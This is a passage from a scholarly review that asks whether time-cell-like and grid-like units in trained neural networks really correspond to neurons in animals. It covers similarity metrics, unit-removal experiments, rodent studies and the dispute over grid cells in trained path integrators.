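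In animals, the percentage of neurons with a firing field depends heavily on the task. Heldman and colleagues ran a control in which the water arrived automatically at the end of the corridor, so the mice had no reason to track anything. Only 0.2 percent of neurons had a firing field, compared with 9.5 percent when the mice had to judge when to lick. In Lin and colleagues' networks, by contrast, peaks appeared even when the task required no timing.

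The share of ramping cells in the same recordings seems to match the networks better, but it doesn't show whether mice and networks ramp alike. Of 7,114 neurons, 37.2 percent jumped in activity when the mouse started running and then gradually declined, and 19.4 percent did the reverse. Together they make up 57 percent, close to the 61.8 percent of ramping units in the state space model. But the classification only compared each neuron's firing in a one-second window before the start of the run with that in a one-second window after it, so a time cell that fired one second into the run would be counted in the first group.

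### Which properties the networks share

The table covers four studies that liken their own units to time cells. "Measured" means the researchers calculated a number for the property, and "heatmap" means readers can judge it only from a sorted plot.

| Property | Recorded neurons | Lin and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | *SpikingGamma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later fields are wider | 0.14 seconds per second in rat hippocampus | heatmap | not tested | measured | heatmap |
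| Peaks crowd toward the start | about half in the first quarter of the delay | heatmap | not tested | heatmap | heatmap |
| Sequence depends on the stimulus or place | 65 percent of bat time cells tuned at one place only | measured | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Response to a new delay | stretches, reorganizes or stays the same | not tested | heatmap, sorted afresh | not tested | not tested |
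| Time against distance | depends on what the task rewards | time against location only | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The time cell properties that networks most often appear to share are also the most likely to arise by chance, since ramping activity alone can mimic them in a heatmap. A similar response to a new delay is much less likely to arise by chance, because the same units must behave in a specific way at both the original and new delays. None of the four studies measured how units respond to a new delay.

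### Three strengths of evidence

The weakest form of comparison is to place a heatmap of a network's activity next to a published heatmap of recorded neurons. *SpikingGamma* does this with units from its own network, which was trained to recognize spoken digits, and time cells from rats that had to judge durations. The paper describes both populations as having a power-law-like pattern but calculates no statistic for either.

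Part of this resemblance comes from the researchers' design choices. Each unit passes its input through a row of ten stores that drain into one another, and the researchers set the initial drain rates so that the combined response would follow a power-law-like curve. This curve improved accuracy on the digits to 92.8 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the better of two alternatives with a single fixed rate.

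Matching statistics are stronger evidence because researchers calculate the same quantity for the network and the brain. Voelker and Eliasmith compared width against peak time in both and found a mismatch that a heatmap would have hidden.

The study by Chen and colleagues shows how to make such a comparison, although it concerns place cells rather than time cells. In recordings from mice watching films, neurons in the hippocampal area CA3 tended to fire about two milliseconds before neurons in the dentate gyrus, which sends input to CA3. The researchers suggested that CA3 predicts what is coming. They trained one recurrent network to predict its next input and another to reproduce its current one, and unit activity preceded the input only in the predictive network.

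They also generated random spikes from the networks' firing rates and computed mutual information the same way for the artificial and real spikes. The same procedure could be used on time-cell-like units. Turning a hidden unit's activity into 30 trials of noisy spikes would remove most of its advantage over a neuron in the usual tests. The match between the networks and the mice is still limited, because the networks learned a single pulse while the mice watched films. The model also has no physical time scale, so it can reproduce the direction of the shift but not its size in milliseconds.

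The strongest evidence would come from giving a network and an animal the same task and either fitting the network's activity to the recordings or calculating how similar the two populations are. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs direct comparison with neural data.

### A population similarity score and its pitfalls

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common similarity score. Gupta and Shenk use it to compare how language models represent short and long horizons, but it works equally well for a network and a brain region. The researcher makes one table for each population, with a row for every time bin and a column for every unit or neuron. If X is the network's table and Y is the brain's, the products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each pair of time bins is within each population. The score measures how well these two sets of similarities agree:

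CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of time bins, H is a matrix that subtracts the average, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two populations can differ in size, and individual units don't have to be matched to neurons.

CKA doesn't change when the axes of a population rotate, so it is insensitive to the feature that defines a time cell, which is a single unit's tuning to a particular time. For example, rotating the ramping unit cos(πx) and the time-cell-like unit sin(πx) by 45 degrees produces two ramping units, yet CKA between the two pairs is exactly 1. A perfect score therefore cannot show that a network has time-cell-like units.

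CKA can also be high because both populations change smoothly. When each population is a single unit, CKA equals the squared correlation between their tuning curves. A straight ramp and an exponential decay with a correlation of −0.94 therefore have a CKA of 0.88, and a rising ramp and a falling ramp have a CKA of 1. Any network whose state drifts steadily through the delay, trained or not, will have a high CKA with any brain region that does the same.

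Even random numbers can score well when there are many units and few time bins. If the entries in both tables are independent noise, CKA is approximately

√( p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n)(p₂ + n)) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of units. With 128 hidden units, 131 time cells and 40 time bins, this comes to about 0.76. The score falls toward zero only when the number of time bins is much larger than the number of units. A version of HSIC that corrects for this bias exists, and averaging over trials does not replace it, because the problem lies in the shape of the tables.

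Researchers can guard against these errors by calculating the score for several comparisons. An untrained network with the same architecture, given the same task, shows how much similarity comes from smooth change alone. Subtracting the average over stimuli from both tables removes the drift common to all trials, so that only timing specific to a stimulus can raise the score. Comparing recordings from two animals with each other shows how high a score can reasonably go. For example, if two rats scored 0.85 with each other and an untrained network scored 0.80 with either rat, a trained network that scored 0.83 would have closed three fifths of the gap, but the whole gap would be only 0.05.

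## What happens when the time-tuned units are removed

A network might not use its time-tuned units even if they matched recorded time cells in every measured respect. Tuning describes how a unit's activity varies over time, not what the rest of the network does with that activity. If a unit peaked at step 12 of every delay but all its outgoing weights were zero, it would pass every test for a time cell, yet deleting it would not change the network's output.

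Neurons can also carry information about time when no behavior depends on it. In *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues (2026) imaged the visual and parietal cortex of mice that had no task while a tone and a striped pattern repeatedly appeared together, at intervals of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Many neurons ramped up or down between stimuli, even in mice that had never encountered the stimuli before, and a decoder could estimate elapsed time from the population's activity. The ramps seemed to be activity relaxing after each stimulus, since an unusually early or late stimulus got almost the same response whether the intervals had been regular or irregular. The same neurons might still help in a task that requires timing, but decoding alone cannot show that they do.

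Removing time-tuned units is a direct test of whether a network uses them. The researcher trains a network, freezes its weights, disables these units and measures how far accuracy drops. Disabling enough units of any kind will damage a network, so this drop has to be compared with the drop from disabling the same number of other units.

### Lesioning and silencing

Lesioning sets a unit to zero at every step and lets the rest of the network react. In an LSTM, this means zeroing both the stored value and the output. Silencing lets the network run normally, but at each step the researcher copies its activity, zeroes the chosen units in the copy and uses the copy to choose an action.

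| | What the next time step receives | What the action layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | full hidden state | full hidden state |
| Lesioning | state with zeros, so the other units change too | the same altered state |
| Silencing | full hidden state | a copy with zeros |

Silencing a unit tests only its direct contribution to the choice, while lesioning it also tests its effect on other units. For example, one unit might hold the stimulus through the delay and pass it at the last step to a second unit, the only one that directly influences the choice. Silencing the first unit would not hurt performance, but lesioning it would reduce the network to guessing.

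Both tests assume that setting a unit's output to zero is a reasonable way to remove it. A silent neuron sends no spikes, but an LSTM unit's output runs from −1 to 1, so zero is the middle of its range. A unit that stays at 0.8 on every trial carries no information, yet zeroing it shifts the input to the next layer by 0.8 times its outgoing weight, which could change the network's choice. Fixing the unit at its average output would avoid this problem.

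### Removing units from trained LSTMs

Lin and colleagues applied both tests to their 50 networks for each task. They disabled 5 units chosen at random from the time-cell-like units, the ramping units or the whole population, then disabled 5 more at a time until they reached 125 of the 128. They repeated the random selection 50 times for each network and type of unit, so that a few unusually important units would not decide the result.

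In the lesion test, accuracy fell as more units were lesioned and eventually approached chance. The drops were equivalent for time-cell-like, ramping and random units in both the duration and memory tasks. Silencing also had similar effects on accuracy across the three groups, but accuracy didn't drop until many more units were silenced. Lin and colleagues concluded that the units matter mostly through the network's recurrent dynamics, and that the layers that choose the action rely on a code spread across many units.

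The difference between the two tests is good evidence for the first conclusion. It is consistent with the long delays in these tasks, because a lesion can disturb the remaining units at every step, while silencing doesn't affect them until the network makes its choice.

Lesions impaired performance much less in the version of the memory task where the correct choice was always left. Time-cell-like and ramping units also appeared in that version, so this is a fairly clear case of temporal tuning that a network barely needs to act.

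Lin and colleagues argue that the tuning arises because the network estimates future reward, but they did not report how removing units affected that estimate. Accuracy measures only the network's choices, so removing the ramping units might have ruined the estimate without lowering accuracy.

### When most units carry the label

If most units are time-cell-like, it is hard to interpret a finding that removing random units does as much damage as removing time-cell-like ones, because most randomly chosen units are then time-cell-like too. Suppose 90 percent of units are time-cell-like, and removing one does twice as much harm as removing any other kind of unit. If the damage adds up across units, removing 20 random units, about 18 of them time-cell-like, does 95 percent as much harm as removing 20 time-cell-like units. Variation between networks could easily hide that difference. If only 20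 percent of units were time-cell-like, the random removal would do 60 percent as much harm, and the difference would be obvious.

The groups of silenced units also overlap more as they grow, because Lin and colleagues added units of other types once they had used up all the units of one type. Any two groups of 125 units must share at least 122. The informative part of each curve is therefore the beginning, where silencing has little effect on accuracy.

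A sharper comparison would remove labeled units in one run and unlabeled units in another. In the 90 percent example, only about 13 units lack the label, so the comparison could remove no more than that from each group. Researchers could instead rank all the units by how sharply they are tuned, then remove the most sharply tuned first in one run and the least sharply tuned first in another. The existing experiment provides no evidence that the label predicts importance, but it could have missed a moderate difference.

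### Reading time on correct and incorrect trials

Researchers can also test whether a timing signal guides behavior by checking whether it is worse on trials with wrong answers. Toso and colleagues did this in rats comparing two vibrations and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that time coding in the striatum was dissociated from the rats' perception of duration.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test on the duration task. They trained a linear decoder to read elapsed time from the units' activity on correct trials, then applied it to both correct and incorrect trials and found it equally accurate on both. Huang, Lin and Richards had already found the same with their larger network, where a decoder identified the time step during a stimulus 99.56 percent of the time. Both papers conclude that encoding time is separate from judging duration.

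This result is weaker than the one in rats because the networks could hardly have produced any other. Without noise or carry-over between trials, activity at a given step of the first stimulus must be the same on every trial, whether the network later answers correctly or not. During the second stimulus, activity at a given step can differ only with the length of the first. The network also samples its answer from the probabilities it computes, so the same hidden state can lead to either a right or a wrong answer. A rat's neural activity varies from trial to trial, so a decoder could have failed on the rats' error trials.

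Besides tracking elapsed time, the network has to remember how long the first stimulus lasted and compare that duration with the second. Decoding the first duration from the hidden state just before the choice would show whether errors come from a lost memory or a poor comparison.

### Fast and slow units in the state space model

Lu and colleagues did find a difference between kinds of unit. In each of four trained state space models, they removed the 50 units one after another and tested each stage on 25,000 trials of the three-stimulus task. When they started with the fastest-rotating units, accuracy stayed high until about 20 were gone, but when they started with the slowest, it fell steeply from the start.

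The slow units are the ones that resemble time cells and ramping cells, so the time-tuned units do seem to matter more here, but their speed is enough to explain the result. Every stimulus in this task lasts a multiple of five steps. If a unit makes a full turn every five steps, the input it accumulates cancels out over each turn, so it ends in the same state after a 10-step stimulus as after a 50-step one, while a slow unit ends in different states. The test also removes ramping and time-cell-like units together, and Lu and colleagues compared the two removal orders only with each other, without a random order as a baseline.

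Removing single units had little effect. The two units whose removal reduced accuracy most, the 35th and 40th, were not part of the visible sequence of peaks. Training included dropout, which randomly set a tenth of the activity to zero, so the networks may have learned to tolerate small losses of activity.

Because this model's units are independent, lesioning and silencing them during a trial are the same operation. The large gap that Lin and colleagues found between the two tests therefore cannot arise here, and any damage comes from the readout losing the removed units' input.

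### Excluding units from a decoder

The study that found place-like units in object-recognition networks used a different kind of removal test. It ranked units by how closely they resembled place, border or head-direction cells, excluded the highest-ranked ones, and trained a new decoder on the rest. Decoding of location, direction and distance to the nearest wall barely got worse, even with a large share of the top-ranked units excluded. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen units gave similar results.

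They then ranked the units by the size of their weights in the original decoder. Excluding the top-ranked units impaired decoding much more, although some decoding was still possible. Resemblance to a place cell was therefore a poor guide to how useful a unit was for finding location, and decoder weight was a better one.

If a retrained decoder can still decode location after some units are excluded, other units in the network must also carry that information. Lin and colleagues did not retrain anything, so their test measured how much the existing network relied on the removed units. A network can rely heavily on a unit even when other units carry the same information, if its readout was not trained to use those other units. The object-recognition networks had no spatial task, so only the decoder could have used the spatial units.

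### Do animals need time cells to remember?

Removing only the time cells from a living hippocampus is impractical, so the animal evidence is less direct. One approach is to remove the memory demand and see whether time cells remain. Salz, Tiganj and colleagues (2016), in *Time Cells in Hippocampal Area CA3*, recorded from rats that ran on a treadmill for 20 seconds and then had to turn the opposite way from the previous trial. In a version without the memory demand, the rats always turned right. Among cells active on the treadmill, 27.3 percent in CA3 and 29.6 percent in CA1 were time cells, and their timing was equally robust in both versions.

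This seems to contradict the 2008 wheel experiment, in which rats with nothing to remember rarely showed such sequences. Salz and colleagues suggest that the earlier control also lacked a fixed order of events. Their rats ran for exactly 20 seconds in both versions, so they could anticipate the end of the run. The result shows that time cells don't require a memory load, but they might still help with memory when a task demands it.

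A second approach is to damage memory and see whether time cells survive. Sabariego, Schönwald, Boublil and colleagues (2019), in *Time Cells in the Hippocampus Are Neither Dependent on Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, lesioned the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus. The rats' working memory got worse, but their time cells did not become rarer. This shows that time cells are not enough for good memory, but not that memory can work without them, which would require finding good memory with few time cells.

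Yuan and colleagues came closer to that combination. Their rats alternated between left and right turns after delays of 10 or 30 seconds. After 30-second delays, the rats still chose correctly 85 to 87 percent of the time, but more than 80 percent of the cells with a limited firing period peaked within the first five seconds. Other cells switched on after about five seconds and kept firing until the delay ended. The researchers could not detect the memory in either kind of cell. Only 4.7 to 5.7 percent of cells fired differently before left and right turns, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. The same method found differences in 50 to 60 percent of cells in the part of the maze where the two paths had separated.

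The single-cell test compared each cell's firing rate over the delay, so it could miss a cell that fired early before left turns and late before right turns. Units in Lin and colleagues' memory task changed their order in this way. The groups of cells that tended to fire together also showed no significant preference for a turn during the delay. However, Yuan and colleagues found that in the 10-second delays, firing on error trials differed from firing on correct trials by more than correct trials differed from one another. They found this in two separate groups of rats, but not in the 30-second delays.

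An odor task by Dorian and colleagues also links time cells to memory. The first odor led mice to expect a delay of a certain length. Accuracy fell when the delay was longer than expected, and on those trials the first odor's time-cell sequence appeared to finish before the second odor arrived. Accuracy hardly changed when the delay was shorter than expected (86.8 percent against 87.5 percent). The researchers suggest that the memory may be set to expire at about the expected time. These results fit the idea that the sequence holds the memory, but the experiment did not disrupt the sequence, so both could depend on something else that fades.

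Some evidence also comes from disrupting circuits. MacDonald and Tonegawa, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuit That Encodes Timing of Events Identified*, studied mice on a similar alternation task. They concluded that inputs from CA2, a neighboring part of the hippocampus, are crucial to the order in which CA1 time cells fire and that these cells support memory. Yuan and colleagues also cite work in which researchers weakened the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus, and found that the sequential firing that survived was closely related to memory performance.

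These findings conflict less than their titles imply. Dorian and colleagues' mice had to remember an odor for 2.5 or 5 seconds, about as long as the sequences lasted in Yuan and colleagues' rats. Time cells could help hold an item in memory for a few seconds but contribute little to a 30-second memory of which way to turn. The tasks and species also differ, so testing this explanation requires giving the same animals both kinds of memory task.

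### Do they need ramping cells to judge time?

There is a similar dispute about the striatum. In contrast to Toso and colleagues' dissociation, *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments* (Gouvêa et al., 2015) reports that as rats judged intervals, the changing activity of their striatal neurons contained enough information about elapsed time to account for their decisions. Inactivating the striatum specifically impaired timing. This shows that the region matters, but not which cells do, because the inactivation shut down ramping cells, time cells and everything else there together.

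The timing signal might also originate elsewhere. *Direct contribution of the sensory cortex to the judgment of stimulus duration* reports that using light to manipulate neurons in the touch area of rats' cortex changed how long the rats judged a stimulus to last, without making their judgments less precise. This is better evidence of a direct role than a drop in performance, which could have many causes. Most interventions only produce such a drop. The experiment is also a better model for network studies than zeroing units. A researcher could speed up or slow down a network's time-tuned units and check whether its duration estimates become longer or shorter.

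### Which animal results the networks reproduce

Lin and colleagues list several animal findings that their networks replicate. The table compares these and the findings above with the evidence from networks.

| Animal finding | Evidence from networks | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Time cells without a memory load (Salz and colleagues) | time-cell-like units when the answer was always left | yes |
| A different sequence for each remembered odor (Dorian and colleagues) | order depends on the stimulus only if the task requires memory | yes |
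| Time coding separate from judgment (Toso and colleagues) | equal decoding on correct and incorrect trials | yes, but the lack of noise nearly guarantees it |
| Sequences mostly over after five seconds (Yuan and colleagues) | peaks throughout a 40-step delay | unclear, since a step has no fixed length |
| Poor memory despite intact time cells (Sabariego and colleagues) | no separate entorhinal region to remove | cannot address |
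| Striatal activity accounts for judgments (Gouvêa and colleagues) | decoded time does not distinguish right from wrong answers | no |

The networks are most useful for the first two rows, because the researchers could change the memory demand while keeping the rest of the task the same. They are least useful for deciding what a brain region does, because an animal lesion removes a whole region, whatever its cells are tuned to, while the network experiments remove selected units from a single layer.

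They also leave open whether time cells help animals learn. *Medial entorhinal cortex plays a specialized role in learning* (Bigus, Lee and colleagues, 2023) linked a region that contains time cells to learning to time intervals flexibly. Yuan and colleagues found that 38 to 55 percent of cells were time cells in rats with less training, compared with 15 to 20 percent in their extensively trained rats, although they used different probes for the two groups. If time cells matter most early in training, removing them from an expert animal could do little harm even if they had helped it learn.

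Lin and colleagues' two-pathway networks show how this could happen. The value pathway had the clearest peaks and ramps, but the network uses that pathway's estimate only during training. Deleting the pathway after training would leave accuracy unchanged, while deleting it at the start could slow or prevent learning. All the network removal experiments described here took place after training. Repeating them at intervals during training, and measuring how many more trials each network then needs, would test whether the time-tuned units help the network learn, the role that best fits Lin and colleagues' explanation.

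## From resemblance to shared explanation

Most researchers who find time-cell-like units in a network hope to learn something about brains as well. The argument that takes them there has four steps:

1. Some neurons pass a test for time cells.
2. Some units in a network trained on task X pass the same test.
3. The units pass because of the training on X.
4. Brains therefore have time cells because they also need to solve X.

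Another version concludes that the units serve the same function in the network as time cells do in an animal. Few papers state either version in full, and some stop before the last step.

Weak criteria undermine the second step, since nearly all units in Lin and colleagues' untrained networks met them. Stricter tests and comparisons with untrained networks can fix this. Moving from step 3 to step 4 raises a separate problem that better measurements of the units cannot solve.

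### When a match counts as evidence

A model that works as the brain does should match brain data. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that researchers often also assume the reverse, that any model matching brain data must work as the brain does. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. If X is the reason brains have time cells, a network that solves X may well develop similar units. But finding such units doesn't establish that X is the reason, because a network that solves Y might develop them too.

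Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, one driven by gears and the other by a microchip. Someone who studied the chip would learn nothing about the gears. They also point out that researchers treat success and failure differently. When a network mislabels an image after a change that people cannot see, researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, and rarely that it is a bad model of human vision. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that their networks with random starting weights solved the three-stimulus task with hardly any sequence, and suggested that the task may be too easy. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the result could not count against their hypothesis.

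The logical objection has a limit, because scientists seldom claim to be making deductions. The blog post Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* makes the general point that most real situations call for learning from experience, where strict deduction does not apply. A match can raise the probability of an explanation without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase:

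odds after the match = odds before × P(match if X is the explanation) / P(match if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that X is the explanation, and that a match would occur 95 percent of the time if it were. If a match would also occur 90 percent of the time under other explanations, finding one raises the chance of X only to 21 percent. If a match would occur just 10 percent of the time under other explanations, finding one raises the chance to 70 percent. Researchers therefore need to know how often a match occurs when X is not the explanation.

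By this standard, time-cell-like units in a trained LSTM provide almost no evidence for any task. Ramping units are better evidence because Lin and colleagues found none before training and almost none in the separate policy pathway.

### What a shared tuning curve leaves out

The functional version of the argument requires more than a matching curve, because rotation, decaying traces and chains of neurons can all produce the same peaks. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) reviews a relevant distinction by the philosopher Carl Craver. A phenomenal model describes or predicts a phenomenon, while an explanatory model also identifies the parts and activities that produce it. Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2011 that an explanatory model has to map onto the real mechanism. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins revised this requirement in 2024 to allow abstraction, so a model doesn't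 need a counterpart for every component of the brain.

Even the looser version requires some mapping. An LSTM's heatmap is only a phenomenal model of time cells until someone specifies what the gates correspond to in the brain. Howard's account of memory maps decaying units to temporal context cells and peaked units to time cells. This mapping makes the account easier to refute, because slow decays in the wrong brain region would count against it.

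If time cells support memory, calling a hidden unit a "time cell" can make it seem to support memory too, even without evidence that it does. One reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* noted that the case for a role of spatial cells in navigation rests partly on experiments that manipulated the cells. That evidence is about particular neurons and doesn't transfer to a hidden unit that passes the same test.

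The match can also be circular if researchers adjust a network until its units resemble neurons and then attribute the resemblance to the task. *SpikingGamma* states that its drain rates were set to produce a power-law-like curve, and Bi and Zhou state that they started from connections that favor sequences. This issue caused a long dispute in the study of grid cells.

### The claim that navigation produces grid cells

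A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever the animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. Grid cells occur in the medial entorhinal cortex and form modules, which are groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. Most researchers think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) cites an experiment in mice in which removing one type of glutamate receptor from this region disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but spared other spatial cells.

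In 2018, two groups reported lattice-like activity in networks trained on path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later reported, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that recurrent networks develop hexagonal grids if they learn to path-integrate and their activity cannot be negative, and they offered a mathematical theory of why. The result is appealing because if training on navigation alone yields such an unusual pattern, navigation probably explains it.

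Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a stream of velocities and had to report its position in a simulated square arena 2.2 meters wide. They varied the type of network, the activation function, the training algorithm, the random seed and the format of the output. They counted a network as having learned the task if its error was below 10 centimeters, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for gridness. Most networks learned the task, but few had such a unit. The search concentrated on settings close to those already known to yield grids, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share of networks with possible grid cells.

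The output format mattered most. A network can give its position as coordinates or through many output units that each respond most strongly near one location, roughly as place cells do. The table lists the formats the researchers tried.

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | none |
| polar coordinates | none |
| Gaussian bumps (activity highest at one location, fading with distance) | none beyond what filtered noise produces |
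| difference of Gaussians (a bump minus a wider bump, which leaves an inhibitory ring) | rare: in a sweep of the most favorable settings, 1 of 1,086 runs beat the tuned version below |
| difference of softmaxes (a related bump-and-ring format), tuned | yes, with a single module |
| the same format with varied widths and several bumps per unit, as in real place cells | none, though position error stayed as low |

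Two runs with the same settings as the one successful run but different random seeds produced poor grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several earlier papers described their target as a difference of Gaussians but used a difference of softmaxes in their code.

### Why the output format matters

In older models of grid cells, the lattice comes from connections between neurons, with excitation nearby and inhibition farther away. Activity organizes itself into waves, and the wave that grows fastest sets the spacing. For such connections along a line, the growth of a wave with spatial frequency k depends on

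f(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k² / 2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k² / 2)

where α_E and σ_E are the strength and width of the excitation, and α_I and σ_I those of the inhibition. Without inhibition, the first term is largest at k = 0, so activity is uniform and no pattern forms. With broad enough inhibition, the largest value can move to

k*² = 2 ln( α_I σ_I³ / (α_E σ_E³) ) / (σ_I² − σ_E²)

which gives a repeating pattern. Doubling both widths halves k* and so doubles the distance between peaks.

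In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, correlations among a network's target outputs act during training much as these connections do. A researcher who chooses the width of the target bumps therefore also chooses the spacing of the lattice. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sweeps, the spacing increased steadily with the bump width. Because the researcher's choice sets the spacing, its agreement with recordings would not confirm a prediction of these models.

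### Replies and rejoinders

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the simulations agreed with their theory, because hexagonal grids appear robustly under the conditions where the theory predicts them and fail to appear elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge of fragility, since any theory holds only under some conditions.

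Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that fragility had never been the main complaint. They argued that the theory explains how target outputs produce lattices, whatever the task. They noted as evidence that Sorscher's group had obtained grid-like units from shallow networks that only reproduced such targets, without velocity input and so without path integration.

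They also disputed some of the results. The reply had reported stable grids for bump widths of 11 to 13 centimeters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths of 8 to 20 centimeters and found that the grids were sensitive to width, even in networks of the same size. Sorscher's group had also released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets, using a different network with dropout that randomly silenced half the units in the relevant layer during training. Reducing the dropout, or changing the learning rate or the training algorithm, removed the lattices but left path integration intact.

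In an earlier preprint, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like units in a network that had no memory and estimated its position from single images. Its output was a set of 256 simulated place cells. In a separate test, an LSTM trained to navigate with place cells covering only part of the room learned well but had no apparent grid. Li and colleagues concluded that grids are a universal code. The results are equally consistent with the output format and training settings producing the grids, with or without path integration.

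The strongest objection to the theory is that it makes doubtful assumptions about the brain. It assumes that place cells as a population treat all locations alike, and that each place cell has an inhibitory ring around its field. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked both assumptions against recordings and concluded that neither is likely to be true.

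### What the 2026 review settles

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington partly agree with both camps. They don't consider sensitivity to parameters fatal, because the brain could use the right parameters, but they take the unrealistic place cells more seriously. They also conclude that path integration is essential to a full explanation, for a reason that the dispute over single units had obscured.

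Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal tuning curves, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees relative to each other, unlike those in real grid cell modules. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, because a movement can then shift activity from one cell to the next by the same rule everywhere. Several modules appear only if the training objective also stops rewarding the network for separating positions that it already distinguishes well. The resulting explanation combines path integration, accurate encoding of position and biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

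The review also reports that trained networks and the brain seem to path-integrate by different mechanisms, despite their similar grid tuning. In the best-supported model of the brain's circuit, cells tuned to both location and direction of movement push activity across the grid, and measured connections between entorhinal layers fit this arrangement. Ordinary recurrent networks trained on path integration rely instead on units with striped tuning, and they can path-integrate without their grid units.

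A good numerical fit can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a puzzle in which networks with single-module grids predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. The method was regression, which predicts each neuron as a weighted sum of units. They suspected that networks with more varied activity score better regardless of any detailed similarity, and measured that variety with the participation ratio:

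(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the population's independent patterns of activity. A single pattern gives a ratio of 1, and ten equally strong patterns give 10. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, and two other groups found a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

Regression would be especially risky for time cells. Weighted sums of narrow peaks that cover a delay can approximate any smooth curve, including a ramp. A network full of time-cell-like units could therefore predict the activity of neurons in a region that has no time cells.

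### Which lessons apply to time cells

The most direct parallel is that networks can solve the task without the tuning, as Lu and colleagues' networks with random starting weights did. The sequences resulted from the choice of starting weights, just as the lattices resulted from the output format.

Hexagonal lattices are rare among networks that path-integrate, so the task alone cannot explain them. Time-cell-like units, however, are common even in networks that have learned nothing, so we can learn little about any task from finding them. A sweep for time cells would have to look for something rarer than a reliable peak, such as fields that widen at the rate seen in animals and peaks whose density falls as 1/t.

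Lin and colleagues also did not build the answer into the training target, since their networks learned from reward and nothing in the reward specified a sequence of peaks. They still influenced the result somewhat, because their choice to discount future reward by 1 percent per step determines how steeply the value must rise. The HiPPO networks are closer to the grid cell case, because their designers chose weights that preserve recent history.

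Nobody appears to have run a sweep of comparable size for time cells. Lin and colleagues trained 50 networks per task, and Lu and colleagues used 90 in total to compare starting weights. That is enough to detect a large effect of one design choice, but not to map the combined effects of many.

The grid cell literature also had a more demanding target than the time cell literature. Dorrell and Whittington list four properties that a theory has to explain together: hexagonal tuning, shifted copies within a module, several modules, and cells tuned to both grid and direction. Some models reproduced only hexagonal tuning. Time cell studies have often required only sequences, which correspond to hexagonal tuning alone.

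### Why convergence can still be informative

Guest and Martin's clocks match because someone designed both to tell the time. No one designs the internal activity of a network that learns only from a task, so a detailed match with the brain needs an explanation. Cao and Yamins proposed one, the contravariance principle. They argue that harder tasks have fewer good solutions, so two systems that solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other.

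In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026), who both signed the 2022 reply on grid cells, turn this idea into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if weighted sums of one layer's units, plus constants, reproduce the other layer's activity, and strongly aligned if single units correspond one to one, apart from scale.

Weak alignment normally says nothing about single units. But suppose two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU puts a kink in the next layer's activity at the point where its input crosses zero. Weighted sums that lose no information cannot remove a kink, so the other network must have a unit that switches on at the same point. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

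share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m, a measure of the task's difficulty, is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity any adequate solution must use. In a layer of 128 units, the theorem guarantees a match for about 10 percent of them when m is 13 and for all of them when m is 128.

Under a further theorem, if two networks without redundant units agree at the last layer, they also agree at the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi argue that convergence between networks and brains is therefore probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether brains are minimal in this sense and whether learning avoids the exceptional weights.

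The time cell networks are far from meeting these conditions. Lin and colleagues could silence many units before accuracy fell, so their networks had many redundant units. Lu and colleagues' networks solved one task both with and without sequences, and Jarne and colleagues' networks solved another with either oscillations or ramps. The contravariance principle predicts such variety for easy tasks. The main theorems also concern layered networks with ReLU or similar units, whereas the time cell networks are recurrent and most use other activation functions.

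Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete accept part of the argument. They expect single units to match only where the demands of the task outweigh everything specific to the system, and they think path integration alone is too weak a demand. Both sides thus think single-unit convergence depends on the same condition, which researchers could test by making a timing task harder. If they are right, independently trained networks should become more alike as the task gets harder, and units that differ between them should disappear.

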